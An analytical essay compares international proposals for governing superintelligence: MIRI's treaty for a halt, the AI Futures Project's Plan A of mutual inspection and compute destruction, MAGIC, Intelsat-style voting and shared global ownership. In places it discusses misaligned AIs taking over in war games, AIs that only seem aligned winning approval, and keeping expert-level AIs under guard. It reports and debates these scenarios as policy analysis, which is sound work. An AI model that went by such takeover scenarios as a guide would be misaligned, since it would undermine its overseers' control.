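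Other supporters of a halt would end it on different conditions. Miotti would let the international agency lift the ceiling once it had "compelling evidence" that it could build and deploy superintelligence safely. An open letter from October 2025, whose signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Prince Harry, asked for a ban until developers could reliably keep superintelligence safe and under control and the public supported building it, according to AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025). MIRI's conditions don't include public support, which could mean anything from a good opinion poll to a referendum in every country. The campaign group PauseAI accepts that alignment may be unsolvable. In that case it thinks nobody should ever train such systems, which would make the halt itself an end state.

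The conditions in MIRI's report would also require researchers to show that their methods work on superintelligence while the treaty stopped them from building anything close to it. They could study existing models, and the technical body could grant exemptions for safety evaluations, but a method that works on a model from 2025 may not work on a much more capable one. The halt could never end if the council insisted on direct evidence, so ending it would mean relying on indirect evidence and accepting some risk, although probably much less than building superintelligence today would involve.

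There is a reasonable argument for not fixing the test now, because the people who have to apply it will know far more about alignment. But a government deciding whether to sign would want to know what it was waiting for, and the draft gives only one sentence to the final stage, the safe introduction of superintelligence. The best clue is the globally monitored project, which suggests that the halt would lead to some form of joint development. The draft leaves for later who would control that project and who would get the benefits.

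### What the authors concede

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the world would forgo useful AI and that industry and financial markets would suffer. The technical body could help by exempting projects such as medical systems and self-driving cars from the ceiling. But if Amodei is even half right about how quickly more capable AI could cure diseases, a twenty-year halt would lead to a great many deaths that AI could have prevented, and exemptions for narrow medical tools might prevent only some of them.

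The United States would also give up its lead. Its lead in models is small, since the report estimates that a Chinese company would catch up in around six months if America paused alone. The lead in chips is much larger, and the draft could erode it by presuming approval for sales of AI chips between members. Washington wouldn't have to sell to China, but it would be awkward to keep refusing a treaty partner whose data centers its own inspectors were watching. The rules on chipmaking equipment are stricter, because equipment keeps producing chips for years after a country leaves the treaty. The council would have to approve each equipment sale, so the United States could still block them.

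Inspections could leak secrets. The technical body would have to pass everything it learned to both governments, and inspectors would see the code and data behind every medium-sized training run. Companies might be able to tolerate leaks, since these runs could use only techniques that both governments had already approved. The problem is harder for armies and intelligence agencies. The draft allows less intrusive checks at their data centers, but a government would be most likely to cheat there.

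The authors also admit that a government could abuse the power to monitor chips and researchers. They answer that the present course is worse, because a company that built an aligned superintelligence might leave between one and ten people in control of it. This is a good answer for anyone who expects superintelligence soon, but someone who doubts that it is coming would see only new surveillance powers to guard against a danger that may not exist.

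The value of a halt depends on the size of the danger. The report argues that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify one, so its case doesn't rely on MIRI's own very pessimistic view. It cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if someone builds AI that outperforms humans at every task. Most of the researchers thought it less likely, but most industries would stop work over a danger that more than a third of their field put at 10% or higher.

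### Would the treaty last?

Alexander's main objection to a long halt in the Astral Codex Ten post is that treaties don't last. The START agreements on nuclear weapons held for a few decades, but the last of them was suspended in 2023 during tensions over Ukraine and expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. Alexander concludes that governments should get what they want from an AI deal within a decade or two.

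If a halt has a 3% chance of collapsing in any given year, it has an 86% chance of lasting five years, a 54% chance of lasting twenty, and a 22% chance of lasting fifty. The 3% is only an illustration, but a halt that needs to last several decades has to be much sturdier than most arms control has been. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970, though North Korea left it and built a bomb. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles had no expiry date, but the United States left it in 2019, accusing Russia of violations.

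To discourage withdrawal, the draft would require a departing country to first give up or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment, and the country would still face attack if it later worked toward superintelligence. This might restrain a small country, but it is hard to see who would make the United States or China hand over its data centers. If either refused, the halt would end almost at once, because that country would still have its chips.

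Scher and colleagues left stronger measures out of their proposed treaty to make it easier to accept and to keep the benefits of existing AI. Each country could install switches that let the other permanently shut down its chips, or new chips could need regular permission from several governments to keep working. Governments could also dismantle the chip industry, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild it. Leaving these measures out may be the right choice, but it also makes the treaty easier to break.

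The veto creates a more immediate weakness, because it limits the strongest inspection power. A member that suspects a secret site can ask for a "challenge inspection", and the suspected country has to give access within 24 hours. But the council must first agree unanimously, whereas in the book's version a majority of the fifteen members could approve the inspection. Although a refusal would be suspicious in itself and both countries would keep spying on each other, the United States and China, the two countries most able to cheat, could each block an inspection of their own territory.

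A treaty that collapsed after fifteen years wouldn't necessarily have failed, since it would have given the world fifteen more years of alignment research. The danger is that the race would restart with more chips than before, which is presumably why the draft lets the council limit how many the world makes each year.

### Could anyone police research?

The authors say they dislike restricting research but consider it necessary. They think it is feasible because few people do the work that matters. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Most researchers want a legal job and a good reputation, so cutting off funding and publication would stop much of the work without any policing.

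This seems right about large laboratories, which need money and staff and would be hard to hide, but it is less convincing about a handful of people with a new idea. The paper concedes that a different approach to AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers, and that the agreement would not survive if that approach succeeded.

The historical precedents are also mixed. In 1975 biologists voluntarily agreed not to do some dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA, and governments have kept much nuclear research secret. The report also cites the American export rules that restricted cryptography until 1996, but that example is discouraging because the government failed to contain the RSA algorithm and eventually relaxed the rules.

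The objection that such restrictions are illiberal is harder to answer. Officials could redraw the line between legal and illegal research as the field changed, so scientists might not know whether a project was legal. People tend to avoid work that might be illegal, so some useful research would be lost along with the dangerous research. In the United States, the restrictions could also conflict with the constitutional right to free speech. The government has long claimed that some nuclear information is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, but the courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. A footnote in the report suggests that governments might treat the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

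The authors reply that the restrictions would be narrow and that nothing less would work. If capabilities can grow through either compute or ideas, limiting only compute would still let them grow through ideas. This is a strong argument that a long halt needs limits on research, but it can equally be an argument against a long halt for anyone unwilling to accept decades of policing ideas.

Delay has made the problem worse. The draft treaty focuses on training because, in August 2025, it wasn't obvious that running existing models could speed up the creation of superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues noted that coding agents have since become crucial to AI engineering. The treaty would let those models stay in use, so a company could break the research ban by running thousands of copies, without hiring anyone for inspectors to interview. A halt signed now would probably have to include monitoring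 what people ask existing models to do. According to the draft, this would probably be more invasive and might not be possible.

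## Could the world build superintelligence slowly, under mutual inspection?

During a long halt, researchers would have to make superintelligence safe without building anything close to it. The AI Futures Project would rather the world kept building AI, but slowly, with the United States and China inspecting each other's work. Its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, describes year by year how this could happen.

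The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027*, a forecast in which superintelligence led to either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Plan A is instead a recommendation, which the group called the least bad plan it currently knew of. In the Plan A story, the American government makes only good decisions, while other governments behave as they normally would, including cheating when they can gain by it. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the plan's six authors, said in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that they put the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5% to 20%.

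### From declared chips to a handover

In this scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without a deal. An American president proposes one to China, which accepts partly because it is losing the race, and in 2029 the two countries declare where their AI chips are. According to Astral Codex Ten, most chips sit in data centers too big to hide, and officials can trace the others through sales records, accounting for an estimated 98.5% of the total. The chips then go into licensed data centers that the other country can audit. Auditors at the chip factories make sure new chips go there too.

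Training would stop for about six months while engineers install monitoring equipment. Data centers could keep serving customers during the pause if they had devices that blocked large training runs. Nobody makes these devices at scale yet, so a government that needed to act quickly would have to switch the chips off and send people to check that they were cold. Kokotajlo thinks the first generation of equipment would cost less than $10 billion and that monitoring would then add between 0.1% and 1% to the price of each new data center.

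Training resumes under total research transparency. Every data center that trains frontier models publishes a running log of its activity, so anyone can see how developers designed a model and what they trained it to value. Data centers that serve customers stay private. Developers also keep model weights closed, because terrorists could strip the safeguards out of an open model, and a covert project could use one to catch up.

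In the early 2030s, existing companies such as Anthropic and Alibaba train new models under a shared ceiling on capabilities. The United States and China raise the ceiling at the same time and by the same amount. They stop raising it in the mid-2030s, when AIs are about as good as the best human experts in nearly every profession. Developers don't fully trust these AIs, so they keep them under guard and put large numbers of them to work on alignment.

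This second pause stops AIs from getting smarter but not from becoming more numerous. Companies keep making chips and robots, and the economy grows so fast that governments limit growth to about one doubling a year by selling tradable permits for compute and robots. They pay the proceeds to citizens as a dividend. By 2036 or 2037, only 8% of Americans have paid jobs. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the scenario, calls its growth rate of just over 80% a year too high and offers a guess of 30% to 60%, which would still be unprecedented.

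In the story, governments hand some of their powers to AIs around 2040, once everyone is very sure the AIs are aligned. Human leaders still decide policy, but the AIs control the nuclear weapons and can refuse to fire them for someone attempting a coup. Superintelligence follows soon afterward, although Scott Alexander writes that if the AIs wanted until 2100 to be certain it was safe, people should let them take that long. The handover would be the hardest part of the plan to reverse, because governments would be giving up weapons they might need to take their powers back.

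None of these dates is fixed. Séb Krier, a critic of the scenario, objected that it leaves too little room for trial and error. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* says the exact opposite is true. Kokotajlo says that nobody in 2037 should stick to a plan written in 2026, and that the second pause could continue indefinitely if alignment remained unsolved. He has already changed his mind about how the plan should begin. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own developers first and then ask China to match it, since a breakthrough might otherwise come while diplomats were still talking.

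A long pause with AI at the level of human experts may be hard to maintain. One commenter on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* expected millions of AIs as good as top experts to produce superintelligence within a few years. The plan relies on the deal to forbid this and on published logs to let outsiders see any attempt. That may be enough, but by then only a political agreement would be keeping AI below superintelligence.

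### Four principles

Kokotajlo sums up the plan in four principles, roughly in order of importance. The first is to buy time. Governments would ban rapid recursive self-improvement and let AI advance at roughly the pace of the past couple of decades. Kokotajlo expects developers to have to stop and start again several times on the way to superintelligence, perhaps with a different design, and doubts that a lead of a few months would give them enough time to do so.

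The second is total research transparency. If everyone publishes their methods, researchers outside the companies can work on safety too, and rival companies have an incentive to point out each other's mistakes. Transparency also makes it harder to build an AI secretly loyal to a chief executive or a president. Kokotajlo compares the logs to the list of ingredients on food, which is much better than relying on the manufacturer's word, though it doesn't prove that the food is healthy.

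His co-authors were less attached to this principle, and some thought ordinary auditing would probably be enough. Kokotajlo replied that companies or governments could fool or corrupt a few auditors, and that a company visited once a month could misbehave for the rest of the month. He also admitted that total transparency is probably the part of the plan least likely to happen. His second choice would be independent auditors who could check the answers they received.

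The third principle, spreading AI widely, mostly follows from the first two, because companies in other countries catch up when nobody can race ahead and the methods are open to everyone. The United States would therefore give up its lead in algorithms, but Kokotajlo stresses that it would keep more compute than China throughout.

The fourth is to make progress reversible. The world would have far more chips in 2035 than in 2029, so if the deal failed, the race would restart at a much higher speed. Under the proposal, the countries would be able to destroy the data centers built since the deal, which would return everyone to roughly the amount of compute they started with. The proposal's term for this is mutually assured compute destruction.

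*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* suggests using two methods together. New American chips could need a regular coded message from China to keep working, and new Chinese chips a message from the United States. In case someone bypassed the codes, each country would also build its new data centers where its rival could easily seize them. The scenario puts China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, American and Canadian forces would move on the Chinese sites, and the operators would destroy their own chips to prevent their capture. The same would happen in Mongolia when Chinese forces moved on the American sites.

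Plan A closely resembles MAIM. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted data centers to be far from cities, and Plan A goes further by putting them outside the owner's territory, where a rival could destroy them without firing missiles at a nuclear power. Plan A does not commit to Canada and Mongolia in particular. Any host would get money and jobs, and it would have some real influence because it could seize the data centers too.

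### Many companies and no global regulator

Plan A aims for a lasting multipolar balance in which many companies, in many countries, have AI of about the same quality. Each country regulates its own companies and can see what the others allow. The major powers form a body called the Consortium, but it has no authority over them. Kokotajlo says the misunderstanding that frustrates him most is the belief that the plan would create a global regulator.

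Compute would be spread more widely too. Tom Davidson, a critic of the plan, reports that the United States' share of the world's AI compute would fall from 80% before the deal to 35% in 2040, while China's would rise from 8% to 20% and everyone else's from 12% to 45%. This would distribute power much better than a lasting American lead, and probably better than MIRI's halt, which gives two countries a veto and most others very little power. Smaller countries would still have little say. Alexander describes them as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers".

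The scenario gives an example of how the powers would settle a disagreement. In 2031 a Chinese company makes progress on continual learning, which would let an AI pick up new skills on the job. This would be worth a lot of money, but developers test a model's safety before release, and a model that kept learning might not stay safe. The whole world soon knows about the work because the logs are public. Chinese regulators think it is fine and American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other until China agrees to a ban that applies to both countries.

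The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has a detailed method for destroying data centers but no procedure for deciding what people may do in them. International agreements are usually meant to replace threats with procedures, as the World Trade Organization's system for settling disputes is supposed to do. A government about to put much of its economy within a rival's reach would want to know what would happen before the rival used that power. The essay asks whether the plan is to have a "regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". It also doubts that such a procedure would be easy to find, since one that suited Washington would tend not to suit Beijing.

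Kokotajlo replied that the authors had debated how much structure to impose and would gladly adopt a better design. Even without one, he thinks transparency and the threat of destruction would be a big improvement on the present. He added in the interview that governments could also apply milder pressure, such as tariffs. He expects a relationship like the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War, with hundreds of officials in constant contact despite the mistrust.

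So there would be options short of destruction, but Plan A's lack of a procedure is still a serious weakness. While the governments argue, a company with its own regulator's approval could carry on, so a deadlock favors whoever is taking the risk. Under MIRI's draft treaty, a deadlock stops the work, because a medium-sized training run can't start until an American and a Chinese inspector have both approved it. Plan A could fix much of this without a global regulator. For example, both countries could promise to suspend for ninety days any technique that the other formally disputed.

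### Who else could use the inspections?

To check that a data center isn't secretly training a forbidden model, inspectors have to see what its chips are doing. *Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the monitoring equipment would make it technically trivial for governments to read almost anything that passed through an AI. If AIs did most of the work, that would include business plans, private advice and opposition parties' strategies.

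The plan does set aside some compute for services that keep no record of what their users ask. According to the essay, the world could devote up to 100,000 H100-equivalents to services with a full privacy promise, up to 100 million to services with a partial one, and up to 100 billion to services with none. If companies used all of these allowances, 99.9% of the compute would come with no promise of privacy. The fully private services would share little more compute than Huawei's Horinger site has today. The plan also bans the release of new open-weight frontier models, so people couldn't get around these limits by running an advanced model on their own machines.

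A government could also easily drop the privacy rules. The deal has elaborate means to stop a country from leaving but none to make it respect its citizens' privacy, and the other governments would lose little if it didn't. One commenter argued that any plan for spreading power has a close variant in which the people carrying it out keep the power for themselves, and that they would always have reason to choose that variant.

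Another commenter thought the change was smaller than it looked, because the American government can in theory already access conversations on large companies' servers, and few people run their own models. But officials now have to go through the company and give a reason, and direct access to the hardware would remove that step.

Kokotajlo mainly replied that surveillance would be worse under every alternative except a halt, since fewer companies would control AI and the public would know less about what they did. He pointed out that a group of governments, some of them real democracies, is far less bad than one global dictator. He also said the plan would still work reasonably well with a much larger private share and without the ban on open weights.

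He should probably make the first of those two changes, because it has few drawbacks and would address much of the complaint. Allowing open weights would be more dangerous. In the same discussion, one author accepted that it would probably eventually lead to terrorists engineering pandemics, though by then the world's defenses might be good enough to prevent the worst.

The comparison with other plans is fair but incomplete. Total research transparency would let citizens watch the developers but not the inspectors. Kokotajlo describes a visiting AI that might help. It would examine all the activity in a data center, report only whether anyone had broken the rules, and then be deleted. Nobody has built this yet, and a government that wanted to spy would have no reason to wait for it.

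### Dry tinder

The build-up of compute creates a different danger, which Davidson describes in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. Plan A would stop AI from improving itself around 2030 while companies went on adding chips. Davidson compares this to a city that stops a fire at its gates and then, to study the fire safely, puts up enormous buildings of dry wood. If the deal failed, all those chips would be available for the race.

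The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute would make an intelligence explosion, a very rapid burst of recursive self-improvement, about five times as fast. If compute has grown by a factor of K, the explosion therefore goes 5^(log₁₀ K) times as fast. In the scenario compute grows about fivefold a year until 2033 and more slowly after that, which gives these results for an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030:

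| Year the deal fails | Compute compared with 2030 | Length of the explosion |
|---|---|---|
| 2031 | 5 times | 4 months |
| 2032 | 25 times | Under 6 weeks |
| 2033 | About 100 times | 2 weeks |
| 2040 | About 10,000 times | 14 hours |

The last figure is hard to believe. A reader of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* pointed out that an experiment that takes a week still takes a week, however many chips one has. If just 5% of the original year consisted of steps like this, the explosion would take at least 18 days. Even that is very little time for governments to notice a violation, agree on what it means and respond.

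Algorithms, as well as chips, could fuel a sudden advance by a cheat. Companies would have to publish their new algorithms, including any that governments then banned as too dangerous, so a cheat could start using several years' worth of banned algorithms at once. The number of companies able to do this would grow every year, because the plan is designed to help those that are behind catch up.

Davidson doubts that compute destruction would solve this. The victim would have to detect the violation within days and destroy the data centers before the cheat could defend them or copy its models elsewhere. Davidson worries most that the victim would be unwilling to act. The fear of retaliation that stops countries from attacking under nuclear deterrence could, in Plan A, stop a country from punishing a cheat, because it would lose its own data centers in return. It might also have to destroy chip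 factories and robots to stop the cheat from quickly rebuilding, and by the late 2030s these would be most of the economy.

In the simple model used earlier for MAIM, with a gain of 100 and a loss of 50, racing was worthwhile whenever the chance of being stopped was below 67%. Destroying compute is a much harsher punishment. If the loss is 200, racing is worthwhile only when the chance is below 33%. Suppose the rival has a 90% chance of noticing in time and a 90% chance of being able to destroy the data centers. To deter racing, the rival must then be willing to carry out the attack at least 41% of the time. A bigger AI economy makes the punishment worse for the cheat, but it also makes the rival less willing to carry it out.

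China would have a further reason to hesitate. Each country keeps its pre-deal amount of compute in storage, where destruction wouldn't affect it. Destroying everything else would increase the American advantage from less than two to one to ten to one. Washington might therefore be tempted to end the deal for reasons unrelated to safety. In a later reply to Kokotajlo, the critic who called Plan A half a deal imagined the reverse, with China destroying everyone's compute because its economy depends less on it. Either government could worry before signing that the other would end the deal this way.

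Kokotajlo accepts that destruction would bring huge losses and says it should. If the losses were small, countries would threaten it over trade disputes. He also accepts that a government might not carry out the threat. He imagines that, after real progress on alignment, an American president announces that the country will go ahead to superintelligence, and other governments object but don't press the button. Even then, he argues, the world would have had several more years to prepare, and the other governments would have held back only because they thought things would probably be fine.

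The first half of that reply is convincing, but the second is less so. A government might hold back because it feared wrecking its own economy, or because its ministers needed a week to decide. Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centers without human approval, which would remove the hesitation but could turn a false alarm into an economic catastrophe.

His better suggestion is to reverse what the plan restricts. Governments would ban new data centers and chip factories, and let AI improve slowly through better software. If the deal failed, anyone who wanted more chips would need a long time to build them. Kokotajlo calls this a very reasonable alternative, and the follow-up post *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* says it would be easier to enforce than the original plan.

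Kokotajlo still prefers to build the chips. Nobody can uninvent an algorithm, and he thinks new kinds of AI are riskier than larger numbers of a familiar kind. A safe design might also need ten times as much compute as an unsafe one, which would be possible only if the chips exist. Davidson acknowledges that better software would be easier for a covert project to steal than chips.

Both men want governments to be able to reverse course, but they differ on what governments could reverse. Chips are physically easy to destroy, but destroying them may be politically impossible. Davidson therefore wants to start with software, since governments could add chips later if they found they needed them. That seems right for the first few years, when nobody would know whether the inspections or the threat of destruction worked.

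How much the risk of a faster intelligence explosion matters depends on how dangerous the present course is. If the present course is 99% likely to end in extinction, a faster explosion can hardly make things worse. Someone who puts the risk at 10%, and expects a shortage of compute to prevent an explosion altogether, has much more to lose. Davidson also worries that a failed deal would leave China much stronger, with America's algorithms and nearly as many chips as America. He still sympathizes with the plan as a whole.

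### When to prefer it to a halt

Plan A is sympathetic to a halt, which it calls Plan S. It says a government should prefer the halt if it expects the deal to be stable, and if building more capable AI early on would do little for safety or would add more risk than it removed. The government should prefer Plan A if the deal looks unstable and more capable AI would be both helpful and safe. The paper says that even a well-run halt could plausibly collapse within a decade or so. Kokotajlo says he might come to favor a halt if he became convinced that such deals could last for decades.

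These conditions leave out the most awkward case, in which the deal is unstable and more capable AI is dangerous. In that case, Plan A would add to the danger, and a halt might not last long enough to reduce it. According to Kokotajlo, people at MIRI expect officials to approve AIs that only seem aligned, before the AIs are good enough to help with alignment. He can't easily dismiss this, since he and his co-authors also think Plan A is most likely to fail by mistakenly approving a misaligned AI, especially in its early years.

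The argument from unstable treaties also works only if Plan A is quick. With a 3% chance of collapse each year, a deal that runs from 2029 to 2040 has a 72% chance of surviving, compared with 54% for a twenty-year halt. But if alignment takes twenty years, Plan A has to last that long too, and a collapse would be worse because there would be more chips.

Kokotajlo, one of Plan A's authors, cites a chance of total catastrophe of about 15% even if governments adopt the plan, and compares this to playing Russian roulette with everyone. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's authors, puts the chance of a great future at 95% if governments carry out the plan well for ten years. The estimate falls to 50% for ten years of crude limits on compute that treat safety research like any other research, and to 20% for no slowdown at all. By these estimates, moving from crude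 limits to a well-executed plan improves the odds more than moving from no slowdown to crude limits.

The group's war games offer weak support for this, because a player decides whether the AIs in them are aligned. Of about a hundred games, roughly ten began with the United States and China already interested in something like Plan A, and those went much better on average. In about two of the ten, however, the players limited compute without looking at how companies used it, so researchers made little progress on alignment. A new American administration then lifted the limits, and misaligned AIs took over.

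Thomas Larsen, another co-author, sets a stricter test for the build-up of compute. He thinks it is a good idea only if covert projects are dangerous enough to make speed valuable, and if both the inspections and the threat of destruction are reliable. If Davidson is right about the threat of destruction, the case for more chips fails, but the plan could keep its slower pace and open research without them.

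Governments could also delay choosing between Plan A and a halt, because both would begin with declared chips and a stop to training. They could take those steps before deciding how long the stop should last. The authors' preferred version of a halt would keep frontier AI from becoming more capable for several years, and development would resume once the world had a plan.

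## Should one international body control frontier development?

Plan A leaves each country to regulate its own companies. Other proposals would give an international body widely varying degrees of control over frontier AI. An inspectorate would check that countries and companies follow common rules. A chip agreement would go further by letting only countries that pass the checks buy advanced chips. Under a joint project, one organization would train all frontier models and everybody else would have to stop.

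### Inspections in exchange for chips

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes an inspectorate and a chip agreement that would support each other. The inspectorate, an International AI Agency, would be modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities and helps countries benefit from nuclear power. The new agency would set safety standards, check compliance and share the benefits of AI, but it wouldn't train models.

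National regulators would still do most of the regulating. A company planning a very large training run would notify its own government, which might eventually have to approve the run. The agency would make sure no government undercut the others. At first it would compare companies' published promises with what independent testers found, and later it might send auditors into data centers. Belfield contrasts this with a 2023 proposal by Trager and others, in which an international organization would certify countries instead of monitoring individual companies and computing clusters. That would be less intrusive, but a government could pass good rules and not enforce them.

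Countries would also need a reason to join, so Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modeled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which restricts nuclear exports to countries that don't comply with the IAEA's safeguards. Members would refuse to sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country that the AI agency hadn't found compliant.

If the United Arab Emirates wanted to build an enormous data center, it would first have to regulate frontier AI, track its chips and accept the agency's checks. If it later broke the rules, it would keep the chips it had but couldn't buy the next generation. Because chips go out of date so quickly, Belfield thinks nobody could stockpile enough to do without access to new ones. The agreement would need active support from only five places: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

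The incentive is much weaker for China. American export controls already keep the best chips from Chinese buyers, so a threat to withhold them adds little. Belfield points out that the agreement would at least give China a way to regain access. But the members would have to be willing to sell to a compliant China, and people who want a lasting American lead would object. Belfield thinks an agency of American allies, without China, is more likely. Such an agency could stop an unregulated laboratory from appearing in the Gulf, but the race between the United States and China would continue outside it.

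Such a body would also take a long time to build. The IAEA began work in 1957 and agreed its model rules for inspections only in the early 1970s. According to *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025), there is no political appetite for anything nearly as elaborate for AI, and the Global Digital Compact that UN members adopted in 2024 doesn't mention such an agency. The Existential Risk Observatory suggests a looser arrangement, in which a treaty would give a network of national AI safety institutes the authority to pause dangerous development. This would use existing institutes, but it would work only if governments let the network stop their own companies.

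### One laboratory for the world

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed a joint project with a complete monopoly on training models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, the same limit as in Miotti's treaty. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do any economically useful task that people can. Member countries would ban larger training runs outside MAGIC and enforce the ban mainly by requiring cloud companies to block them. Belfield puts GPT-4 at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twenty times the limit, so no company could have trained it under the ban.

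MAGIC would start with models about as capable as GPT-4 and try to build equally capable ones that were provably safe. If it succeeded, it would slowly make them more capable. Otherwise, it would stop and wait for new ideas. Members would share the benefits, and Hausenloy and colleagues expect the first to be scientific tools, such as medical research systems. Any country could join, but access to the most sensitive work would be much more restricted.

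The best argument for this design is that a laboratory with no competitors has no commercial reason to hurry. But it would also have no rivals to point out its mistakes. Its scientists would work in separate groups, with their computers disconnected from the internet, and could go to prison for revealing secrets. This secrecy, which is nearly the opposite of Plan A's total research transparency, would keep out spies and terrorists, but also most of the people who might notice a flaw. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that centralizing safety research could slow it down, and suggest that a network of fewer than ten laboratories might be a compromise.

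The MAGIC proposal gives no voting rules and sets aside whether governments would agree to the ban. It also doesn't specify who at MAGIC would decide when a design was safe enough to expand, or who could overrule them.

### How Intelsat divided the votes

Intelsat, which the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to run communications satellites, shows what voting rules a dominant country might accept. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States started with 60.1% of the votes and could never fall below 50.5%, which gave it a veto. But fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5% of the votes, so the United States also needed support from at least some European members.

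If the members couldn't agree within 60 days, the extra requirement for some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, fell to 8.5%. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay a decision but not block it permanently. In return for these favorable terms, the United States promised to renegotiate, and the permanent rules that took effect in 1973 capped its share at 40%.

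Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts this to AI. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Taiwan wouldn't be a founder, partly to make it easier for China to join later. The project would hire one or more AI companies and pay for much larger training runs than they could otherwise afford. Members would need its approval to train any model of their own with more than 10²⁷ FLOP, about twice Epoch AI's rough estimate of the compute used to train Grok 4.

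| Holder | Share of the project |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The eight other founders together | 15% |
| All countries "in good standing" | 10% |
| For sale in stages to other countries and to companies | 23% |

Votes are proportional to shares, except that companies get no votes. The United States could make ordinary decisions alone. For major decisions, such as when to release a model or what limits to put on its values, Forethought proposes requiring two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of nine).

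The founders' vote is essential, yet the proposal's draft treaty leaves it out. If unsold shares carry no votes, the United States would begin with 52 of the 77 votes in use, or 67.5%, and could make every major decision alone. The same would happen if companies bought all the remaining shares. Even if other governments bought them, everyone else combined would have only 48% of the votes. Enforcing the treaty also counts as a major decision, so the United States could block any penalty against itself.

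Like Intelsat, the project would begin with temporary rules. Its members would have to agree on permanent ones within five years of building AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. In the 1960s everyone expected America's lead in satellites to shrink, so its allies could afford to wait for a better deal. Forethought acknowledges that if American dominance in AI grows instead, the United States may be less willing to give up influence. The allies would then renegotiate when they had the least to offer, so they should get more of what they want into the temporary rules.

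Smaller powers could also work together without giving anyone a monopoly. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* cites Airbus and CERN as precedents. A partnership like this would give its members more influence over AI governance, but it would also add a competitor to the race.

### Pooling the chips themselves

The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy would put most of the world's frontier compute under a body called the International Organization Controlling Compute Resources. Its early structure would resemble the European Coal and Steel Community, which placed the coal and steel industries of recent enemies under a shared authority after the Second World War. A strong executive would run the data centers, and a parliament could dismiss the executive. Member countries would later get some of the compute back for approved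 uses, perhaps in proportion to their population and needs.

The plan would build MAIM into the institution by letting a minority of members stop the work. The suggested threshold for switching off the data centers is about 30% of members, though it could be higher. As a last resort, a single country could bomb the sites, which would be far from cities.

With fifty members, fifteen could shut down frontier AI for the other thirty-five. This gives small countries far more protection than Forethought's plan, because no superpower could shield a dangerous project by outvoting them. But the fifteen could also threaten a shutdown to win a trade dispute. A threshold above 50% would make that harder, though it would also let half the members protect a project that frightens the rest.

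### Selling shares instead

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes spreading ownership of AI without requiring governments to run a project jointly. One or more ordinary companies would build AGI, and people, pension funds and governments worldwide could buy their shares. In the version with a single American company, each foreign country might be limited to owning about 20%. The American government would still regulate the company but would promise not to nationalize it. Bostrom considers the present situation a rough approximation of this model, which makes the model much easier to adopt than a treaty.

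Bostrom argues that it would also be fairer than a US national project. On the Gini scale, where 0 means everyone has the same and 1 means one person has everything, a project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else scores about 0.96. Bostrom estimates that global share ownership scores 0.90 to 0.92, which is slightly lower but still extremely unequal. The poorest countries would have very little influence.

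Profits would also be easier to spread than control. Bostrom's illustrative example has three classes of stock, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share. If the founders held 1% of the shares, all in the top class, and everyone else held the lowest class, the founders would have 91% of the votes. Bostrom would prefer votes to be widely distributed too, but founders often want to keep control. The United States could also forbid the company to release a product, a power that no foreign shareholder could buy.

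A rival government might still prefer shares to nothing, since they would give it some of the profits and a small say. Accepting shares would be a much smaller concession than closing its own laboratories, which a world monopoly requires.

### The offer of 1946

The United States once offered to put its most dangerous technology under international control. Early in 1946, consultants led by David Lilienthal studied how to prevent an atomic arms race. They saw "no prospect for security" in a ban that relied only on inspections (quoted in HistoryCentral's *Baruch Plan For Atomic Controls Announced*), because inspectors wouldn't always know what to look for (The Spectator, 1946). They therefore wanted an international authority to do the dangerous work itself, so that it would have the best experts. MAGIC rests on a similar idea.

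Bernard Baruch presented an altered version to the United Nations on June 14, 1946. In the speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan*, he proposed that the authority own or manage all potentially dangerous atomic activities, starting with the raw materials. He also demanded punishment for violators, with no veto to protect them. Time's *international faces to the sun* reported that the United States would give up its superiority in stages if other countries signed the charter and gave up their vetoes on these matters.

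The Soviet Union wanted the United States to disarm before the Soviets accepted strict controls, while the Americans wanted the controls first, so each side was asking the other to take the first big risk. Smith, the American ambassador in Moscow, reported by telegram that the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, had proposed banning atomic weapons and destroying the existing ones, which only the United States had.

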